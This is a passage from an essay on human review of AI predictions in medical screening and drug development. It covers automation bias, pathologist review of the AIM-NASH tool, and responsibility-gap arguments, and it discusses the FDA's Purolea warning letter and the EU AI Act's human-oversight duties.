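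*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 women compared with 93. The ratio of the rates was 0.88 (95% range 0.65 to 1.18). The range stays below 1.20, the limit set in advance, so the researchers could conclude that AI support was not meaningfully worse. But the range includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

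Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain came from finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 at screening, because interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found later, or perhaps never. Many were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the European position paper cites this as a sign of real benefit.

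MASAI is strong evidence that a well-designed combination of radiologists and AI can match double reading with much less work. But it compared two whole screening systems, so it does not show how often radiologists noticed that the AI was wrong.

### Losing the skill to check

The independence calculation is also valid only if the reviewer's error rate stays constant. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after they became used to working with it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

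This was a comparison over time, not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that there is still little evidence on whether such tools improve or erode doctors' skills over time.

If the drop is real, it matters for any company that relies on its reviewers as a safeguard. If the reviewer who used to catch 80% of hazards declined by the same proportion, about a fifth, she would catch 63%. Even if she examined every case and her errors were independent of the model's, the share of hazards both miss would rise from 4% to about 7.4%.

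### AIM-NASH in liver-disease trials

The clearest example of human review in drug development involves AIM-NASH, a tool from the Boston company PathAI. It scores liver biopsies in trials of treatments for MASH (formerly NASH), a disease in which fat in the liver leads to inflammation and scarring. Pathologists grade fat, inflammation, swollen cells (ballooning) and scarring (fibrosis). These scores help determine who can enter a trial and whether the drug worked, but pathologists often disagree about them.

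EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes how pathologists review the AI tool's scores. One pathologist checks that the sample is usable, looks for signs of other disease, and then accepts or rejects each score. The pathologist accepts a score within one point of their own. If the difference is two points or more, they reject the score and a second pathologist does a review. If the two pathologists cannot agree, the first one's scores are final.

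The main validation study covered 1,501 biopsies and compared each method with an expert panel's consensus. The table reports agreement as a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Small disagreements lower the score less than large ones.

| Feature | Pathologist alone | AIM-NASH alone | Pathologist with AIM-NASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 |
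| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 |

The tool clearly improved the scoring of inflammation and ballooning. The pathologist's review added almost nothing, at most 0.017 for fibrosis, partly because the rules did not let pathologists change a score when they differed from the tool by one point. This happened in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature. They differed by two points in fewer than 2% of cases. The review may still be valuable for catching unusable samples and other diseases, which these figures do not measure.

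Pathologists using the tool also agreed with one another almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.9 or more. This agreement is weak evidence that their scores were accurate, because two pathologists who both accept the tool's score will agree even if it is wrong.

EMA qualified AIM-NASH to help a single central pathologist enroll patients in phase 2 and 3 trials and evaluate biopsy-based results. EMA's opinion covers only the current, locked version. In December 2025, FDA qualified it as its first AI drug development tool, to help pathologists assess disease activity in MASH trials (FDA, 2025). FDA says pathologists are fully responsible for the final interpretation. Neither agency qualified the tool to work without a pathologist, although its scores were about as accurate without one as with one.

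### Designs that make review more useful

Changing who reads which cases is the best-supported way to improve review, with evidence mainly from breast screening. Suppose a reviewer has time to examine only 20% of the model's negative predictions. If she picks them at random, 16.8% of hazards go undetected, as before. If she examines the 20% about which the model is least certain, and these include 60% of the hazards it missed, 10.4% go undetected for the same amount of work.

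MASAI used a form of routing in which the AI's risk score determined whether a second radiologist read an examination. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial does not support leaving low-scoring examinations to the AI alone. Routing also directs attention away from the model's confident mistakes. In the study of different software versions, the older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. For the newer version, the figures were 93.5% and 44.5%. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the examinations of more than half of the women with interval cancers, though many of those cancers were probably not visible at the time.

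A second reader helps most if neither reader knows what the other concluded. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score sent the examination to a conference of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged it. This arrangement outperformed ordinary double reading, but it saves no reading time and adds cases for the conference.

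Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before seeing the model's takes fewer resources, but the evidence for it is weaker. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues did this and still gave up correct answers. The 2026 trial summarised in *AI Consilium* tested AI as both a first and a second opinion, and doctors improved with either. An early answer is more useful if disagreements with the model go to someone else, instead of letting the reviewer quietly change their mind. That person has to be accurate, though. In the CORA study, either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first in 219 decisions. A third person settling these would have to be right more than 78% of the time to do better than CORA alone.

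Warnings about specific answers also show some promise. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each answer, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial cannot separate the effects of the two parts of the warning. The traffic light also gave physicians a second opinion from other models on each answer, which is more than a reminder to be careful.

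A company can plant known hazards in its own reviewers' work to measure how many they catch. If they catch 30 of 50, the true rate is probably between about 46% and 72%, which is a rough estimate but much better than assuming 80%. Someone has to remove the planted cases before anyone acts on them. It is still unclear whether planting errors also makes reviewers more careful, because the trials described here used planted errors only to measure reliance.

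The last option is to record every override and later check who was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better when participants learned the outcomes. When people received this feedback, explanations were associated with better results than either people or AI achieved alone, and without it, with worse results. Other differences between the studies might explain this, but it is plausible that people learn when to trust a model only by seeing when it was wrong.

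Overturn rates like those from ICH M7 reviews cannot provide this feedback. The operator monitoring in draft Annex 22 can do so only if somebody checks the results. A toxicology team would need Ames tests for some of the predictions its reviewers accepted and some they overturned. Testing only the overturned ones would not reveal the model errors that the reviewers missed.

### Whether to restrict overrides

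If the model is usually right when it disagrees with a reviewer, letting reviewers overrule it freely will lower accuracy. CORA was right in 78% of such disagreements, so a physician who knew only that they disagreed should have accepted its answer.

The one-point rule for AIM-NASH follows this reasoning. For inflammation and ballooning, pathologists working alone agreed with the expert panel much less than the tool did, so letting them change scores freely would probably have made the results worse. For fat and fibrosis, the tool and the pathologists did about equally well. There the rule's main benefit is consistency, which helps in a trial because random differences between pathologists can hide a drug's effect.

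The main objection is that average accuracy mostly reflects common cases, while people may be most needed for rare ones. Only 0.8% of the biopsies in the validation study had no inflammation, and 0.9% had no fibrosis. EMA observed that the tool was worse than pathologists at recognising stage 1 fibrosis and at ruling out stage 3, though EMA was unsure whether this was due to chance. A one-point error can also matter a great deal. MASH trials mainly enrol patients with fibrosis of stage 2 or above, and some count an improvement of one stage as a success. In those trials, the rule stops pathologists from correcting an error as large as the improvement that counts as a success.

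I agree with this objection about the tool, but I don't think we can assume the reviewers will do better. A case that is rare for the model may also be rare for the expert, and the physicians in the study of rare blood diseases did not reliably resist misleading advice. A case's rarity is a reason to examine it more closely, but it doesn't show that the reviewer's answer is better.

A sensible compromise is to let reviewers override a model only for certain reasons. The EMA's procedure lets pathologists reject a biopsy because the sample is poor or shows another disease, whatever the size of the disagreement. Similarly, a toxicology team could let a reviewer overturn a QSAR prediction because of an unpublished Ames result, but not because a score of 0.62 seems too high.

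When the rule prevents a reviewer from overriding the tool, the team should also record what the reviewer would have concluded. PathAI plans to track one-point disagreements, collect extra biopsies with the rarest scores and compare the tool's results with expert consensus. If pathologists turn out to be right more often than the tool about early fibrosis, they should be allowed to change those scores.

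## Who answers for a decision informed by a model

Suppose two QSAR models predict that an impurity is not mutagenic, a toxicologist signs the assessment, and years later a laboratory finds that the impurity is a mutagen. People will ask who was responsible, but "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four in 1968, and *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) revised his list to suit AI. For decisions about drugs, it helps to separate five.

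| Kind of responsibility | What it means | Who has it for the impurity |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the outcome | Being part of what brought it about | The models, the toxicologist and the managers who decided not to test |
| Having a task | Holding a role with duties, before anything goes wrong | The toxicologist, who had to review the predictions, and the manager, who had to make that possible |
| Being answerable | Owing an explanation to someone entitled to ask for it | The company, to the regulator, and the toxicologist, to the company |
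| Being blameworthy | Having done wrong without a good excuse | Perhaps nobody, if everyone followed a sound procedure |
| Being legally liable | Owing compensation or facing a penalty | Usually the company, in some legal systems even if nobody was at fault |

A model can be one of the causes, but it has no duties, and a regulator cannot fine it or bar it from the industry. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, argue more generally that only humans can be moral agents, because AI systems lack autonomy and sentience. Drug companies do not need to settle that question, because the law places the duties on people and companies.

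ICH lets a company clear an impurity when two models both predict that it is not mutagenic. A company that follows this rule will sometimes clear a mutagen, and it then has to explain what happened even though it may have done nothing wrong. A toxicologist who signs assessments without reading them is at fault even if every impurity turns out to be harmless.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

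Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is justly responsible. With an ordinary machine, he wrote, the operating manual tells users what to expect and so gives them control. If someone uses a candle normally and burns the house down, the user is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. His argument about learning machines has two premises and a conclusion:

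1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. Nobody has this control over what a learning machine does. Its programmers did not write the rules it follows and cannot read them from a neural network's weights, and its users know even less.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible when such a machine causes harm.

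One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, for use in rural areas without a senior pathologist. Its developers made missed cancers very unlikely but took much less care to avoid false alarms, which are less dangerous but can cause healthy patients great distress and expense. They made the system's limitations known. Matthias thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

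He rejected the idea that a pathologist should check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the system was meant for places with no pathologist. Drug companies usually have experts, so this reason for rejecting expert review rarely applies to them.

### Does responsibility require control?

Blame seems to require control, but other kinds of responsibility do not always require it. Under strict liability, a company has to compensate people for harm even if it was not at fault. A manufacturer also has to answer to regulators for a defective batch even when a supplier's hidden mistake caused the defect. The argument therefore shows at most that nobody is to blame.

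Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a culpability gap and describe three others. A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their decisions to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis. A public accountability gap arises when officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens. An active responsibility gap arises when the people who build or use AI do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or cannot or will not fulfil it.

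Strict liability helps victims get compensation, but it does little about these other gaps. A company can pay without explaining why it trusted its model, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a rich company may find it easy to pay. Liability also usually requires proof of harm, so a company that takes reckless risks may escape it by luck.

### Does anyone have enough control?

The premise that nobody has enough control is weaker, because it depends on what people have to foresee. No one can predict which impurity a QSAR model will misclassify, but in the earlier example with a 10% base rate, the company knew that 2.5% of the impurities it cleared would be mutagens and chose to accept that risk.

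Matthias dismissed this kind of knowledge. He wrote that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, this does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors, so it does not help to settle who is responsible. This standard seems too strict. A surgeon does not know which patients will have complications, but still answers for recommending an operation with a known complication rate. Likewise, knowing the error rate was enough for the company to choose between accepting the impurities and testing them.

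Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a similar point about control over deployment. If a manager at a car company puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour, the manager can be to blame for that decision, even if nobody foresaw a particular crash. They consider it more controversial to blame the developers, who have less power over such decisions.

The company has a poor excuse if it never measured the model's error rate, because it could have tested the model. It has a better excuse, and there may be nobody to blame, if the model fails on a molecule that passed every reasonable check, like the ordinary benzene compounds for which the brain-barrier model gave wrong predictions with high confidence.

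The premise is strongest for systems that keep learning during use. In another of Matthias's examples, a lift adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. Tests of such a system can quickly go out of date. Most models that drug companies use stay fixed between releases, and draft Annex 22 would require fixed models for critical uses in manufacturing.

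### Small faults and assigned roles

Sometimes many people each contribute a little to a harm. For example, a laboratory might have recorded an Ames test result wrongly, a vendor might have trained a model on it, and a hurried reviewer might have failed to notice that the model's prediction was odd. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that bureaucracies and companies had it long before machine learning.

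*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes sharing responsibility. This may be fair, but a regulator who finds a defective drug needs someone who will respond. A company can assign that role in advance, so that one person or body answers for the whole decision, however small their own mistake was. Being assigned the role does not make them blameworthy.

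Other philosophers think the gap matters less than Matthias did. Simpson and Müller argued in 2016 that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that society accepts this if everyone took reasonable precautions. They would accept blameless AI failures too, if the failure rate is as low as technology allows and the risk to each person is as small as possible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves too much to engineers, because deciding what counts as reasonable is partly a moral and political question. For example, a chemist has no special authority to decide on behalf of patients how bad it is to miss a mutagen compared with controlling a harmless substance.

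Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. "Tracking" requires that the people and machines together respond to the reasons that matter to those concerned, such as patient safety. "Tracing" requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do, knows they may have to answer for it, and is able to do so.

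An explainable model is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A manager can know that a model is opaque and often wrong about new chemistry, and decide for that reason not to use it. The proposal is only an outline, though, and does not specify how much understanding is enough.

### The moral crumple zone

Naming a responsible person can create a different injustice. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human.

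One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched off and left the pilots in control. One pilot raised the nose, which is the wrong response to a stall. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

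The official report described the pilots' mistakes as well as problems with their training and the system's feedback, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

The pilots did make a serious error, which Elish does not deny, but she argues that the blame they received was out of proportion to their control. Early headlines also blamed human error for the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level in a crucial tank and were relying on an indirect one that was wrong.

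Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Her cases show that operators sometimes take the blame, but a few famous accidents cannot show how often this happens.

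If a company chooses the model, sets the deadline and needs only a signature from the expert reviewer, that signature may make the process look safer without giving her any real chance to stop a mistake.

### When it is fair to hold someone to account

Matthias's requirement that people know the facts and have a choice is a good standard for blaming an individual. In practice, it leads to four conditions:

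- **Authority to refuse.** The reviewer can reject the prediction, order a test or stop the process without anyone punishing her for it. Otherwise she has no real choice.
- **Relevant information.** She knows the model's version, its error rates and its limits, and can see the other evidence.
- **Time.** She can examine that evidence before somebody acts.
- **Competence.** She has the training to understand the evidence and to notice when something is missing.

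If a condition is missing, responsibility usually moves to whoever could have provided it.

Suppose a manager gives a toxicologist 30 seconds to review each prediction, or 960 predictions in an eight-hour day. The toxicologist cannot look up related molecules or read the notes behind an alert. If she misses a problem that only such work would reveal, the manager is mainly to blame. She still answers for what she could have done in 30 seconds, such as noticing that the form shows the wrong molecule. She also does wrong if she signs a statement that she reviewed evidence she never saw.

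The same 30 seconds may be enough for a quick visual check of a chemical that both models cleared. If the company chose this policy knowing that some of these chemicals will be mutagens, the company is responsible for the policy and the reviewer is responsible only for the check.

Suppose a model flags an impurity as a likely mutagen, an expert overrides it, and the model turns out to be right. If good evidence had lowered the chance that the impurity was a mutagen to 3%, below the company's 5% threshold, her decision was reasonable, even though about three in every hundred such decisions will turn out wrong. If she cleared the impurity only because the score seemed too high, she is to blame, and would be even if it had turned out to be harmless.

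Companies can easily give reviewers the wrong incentives. Suppose a reviewer disagrees with the model 100 times and is right in 60 of those cases. If the company punishes wrong overrides but never wrong acceptances, she risks 40 penalties by overriding the model and none by accepting its answers. She will learn to accept them, and the company will make 60 mistakes instead of 40.

Suppose a company tests an online model, the supplier replaces it without telling anyone, and the new version clears a mutagen that the old one would have flagged. The company's reviewer is not to blame, because she had no reasonable way to know that the model had changed. The supplier probably is to blame, especially if its contract required notice of changes. The company still has to answer to the regulator, and it could have protected itself by running the same 100 chemicals through the model every morning and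 comparing the results. If an update changes 3% of predictions at random, at least one of those 100 results will change about 95% of the time.

### How regulated science assigns duties

Drug regulation assigns responsibility for a clinical trial in advance to the sponsor, usually the company developing the drug. ICH's guideline on good clinical practice lets the sponsor pass tasks to contractors, but the sponsor keeps ultimate responsibility. In the Drug A example, if a contractor's model chose which participants could go home, the sponsor would still have to justify using the model.

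US drug manufacturers must have a quality unit with both the responsibility and the authority to approve or reject products, procedures and specifications. It needs both because a unit with responsibility alone could advise against a product but not reject it.

In the European Union, a Qualified Person, who has the scientific education and experience required by law, certifies each batch of medicine before release. This makes clear who has to answer, but it could also make that person a crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over, because no one can personally inspect every vial. If a camera system does the inspection, the Qualified Person needs its test results for each type of defect and a list of any changes since those tests, and must be able to hold a batch that managers want to ship.

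### The Purolea warning letter

FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter, dated 2 April, to a small manufacturer of homeopathic drugs that tried to blame an AI system. Manufacturing Chemist reports that the letter is believed to be the first FDA enforcement action to name misuse of AI as a manufacturing violation.

During an inspection in October 2025, the company told investigators that it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA's rules. The agents had written procedures, specifications that set the standards a product must meet, and the master records that tell workers how to make and check each product. FDA found that the company had failed to review these documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with the rules. It cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), the part of the US manufacturing regulations under which the quality unit approves or rejects procedures and specifications.

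The investigators also found that the company had sold its drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The company replied that it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent's output had never included it. FDA treated this as evidence of overreliance on AI, not as an excuse, and cited 21 CFR 211.100 for the missing validation. If the company resumes making drugs, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any AI output used for manufacturing compliance.

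AI was only part of the problem. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the facility. The company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes, had not properly tested its ingredients, and had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release. It had stopped production by the time of the letter. We therefore cannot tell from this case how much harm the AI documents did, and a company with so few controls might have written poor documents without AI. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports an attorney's view that the action does not mean FDA opposes AI.

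The violation concerned AI-generated documents, so it does not establish how companies should review a QSAR prediction. A competent person can check a written procedure by comparing it with the regulations line by line, but no one can check a prediction that way, because an incorrect "non-mutagenic" result looks the same as a correct one.

The principle that a company cannot pass its duty to a tool still applies to predictive software. FDA told Purolea that manufacturers are responsible for the quality of their drugs whatever agreements they have with contractors, and a company that blamed its QSAR software would probably get a similar answer. The letter also shows why reviewers need to be competent. Even a careful reader of the AI's documents would have missed the lack of validation without already knowing that the law required it. Similarly, when the software raises no alert, a toxicologist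 has to know which hazards it was not designed to detect.

There was no responsibility gap at Purolea. The owner chose to use AI agents, could have read the regulations or hired a consultant, and had the authority to delay sales.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. *Article 14* of the Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

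These duties come close to the four conditions above, but neither list mentions time. "Support" could include it, and 30 seconds might not count as effective oversight, but a company could dispute both interpretations. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, though the trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness may not be enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that "effective" oversight is still hard to define and that testing for compliance will be complex.

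A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so they do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, education and law enforcement moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. The National Law Review includes medical devices among these products, so the later date matters for software that reads scans.

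Much of the AI in drug development will fall outside these duties. The Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, which should cover an in-house model for choosing molecules. A hospital that later used a research model to diagnose patients could not rely on the exemption. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include predicting impurities or releasing batches, but drug law still applies to both, so the company has to answer for its decisions.

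### Regulators and authors who use AI

In June 2025, FDA introduced Elsa, a language-model assistant that helps its staff, including scientific reviewers, read, write and summarise documents. If a summary left out a side effect, a reviewer could approve a drug without knowing about it, so FDA's reviewers need the same four conditions as a company's toxicologists.

FDA exercises public power, so unlike a private company it also has a duty to explain its decisions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that when public bodies use AI, discretion can shift from officials to technical staff and outside suppliers, whose work is harder for the public to examine. When FDA refuses a company's application, it should give reasons that a named official understands and can defend. This is easier if the official has read the underlying data as well as the summary.

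Scientific journals have reached a similar conclusion about authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, does not allow AI tools to be listed as authors because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. Human authors must disclose their use of AI and answer for what it produced. Even if an AI system did most of the analysis for a paper, a person would still have to investigate and correct any error a reader found.

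### A record of the decision

A company can make all of this easier by keeping a short record of each important decision. The record describes what somebody did with one prediction, so it complements M15's assessment table, which explains why a model is suitable for a type of question. The reviewer should complete the record before anyone knows the outcome, because it is easy to invent good reasons afterwards.

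The example below is for the invented impurity with a score of 0.62, which only the statistical model flagged. Its starting figure of about 25% comes from the data Amberg and colleagues collected. The record also names the person who set the threshold, so the reviewer does not take the blame for a choice she did not make.

| Part of the record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the company treat this impurity as non-mutagenic? The head of safety, by name, set the threshold for controlling it at a 5% chance of being a mutagen |
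| Model version | The name and release number of both models, the date of the run, and confirmation that the fixed test chemicals gave their usual results |
| Output and uncertainty | Rule-based model: negative. Statistical model: positive, with a score of 0.62. About 25% of chemicals with these results are mutagens, with a range of 20% to 29% |
| Domain check | Both models cover the whole molecule, and the suspicious fragment appears in the statistical model's training set |
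| Other evidence | Two close relatives with the same fragment in the same surroundings were negative in full Ames tests. Neither was in the training set |
| Decision | Treat the impurity as non-mutagenic, in class 5 |
| Reasons for the override | The reviewer judges each negative result to be three times as likely if the impurity is harmless. If the two results are independent evidence, they lower the chance from 25% to about 3.5%. She would order an Ames test if either result proved unreliable |
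| Named decision-maker | The senior toxicologist, by name, with the date. She had the authority to order a test and spent two hours on the review |
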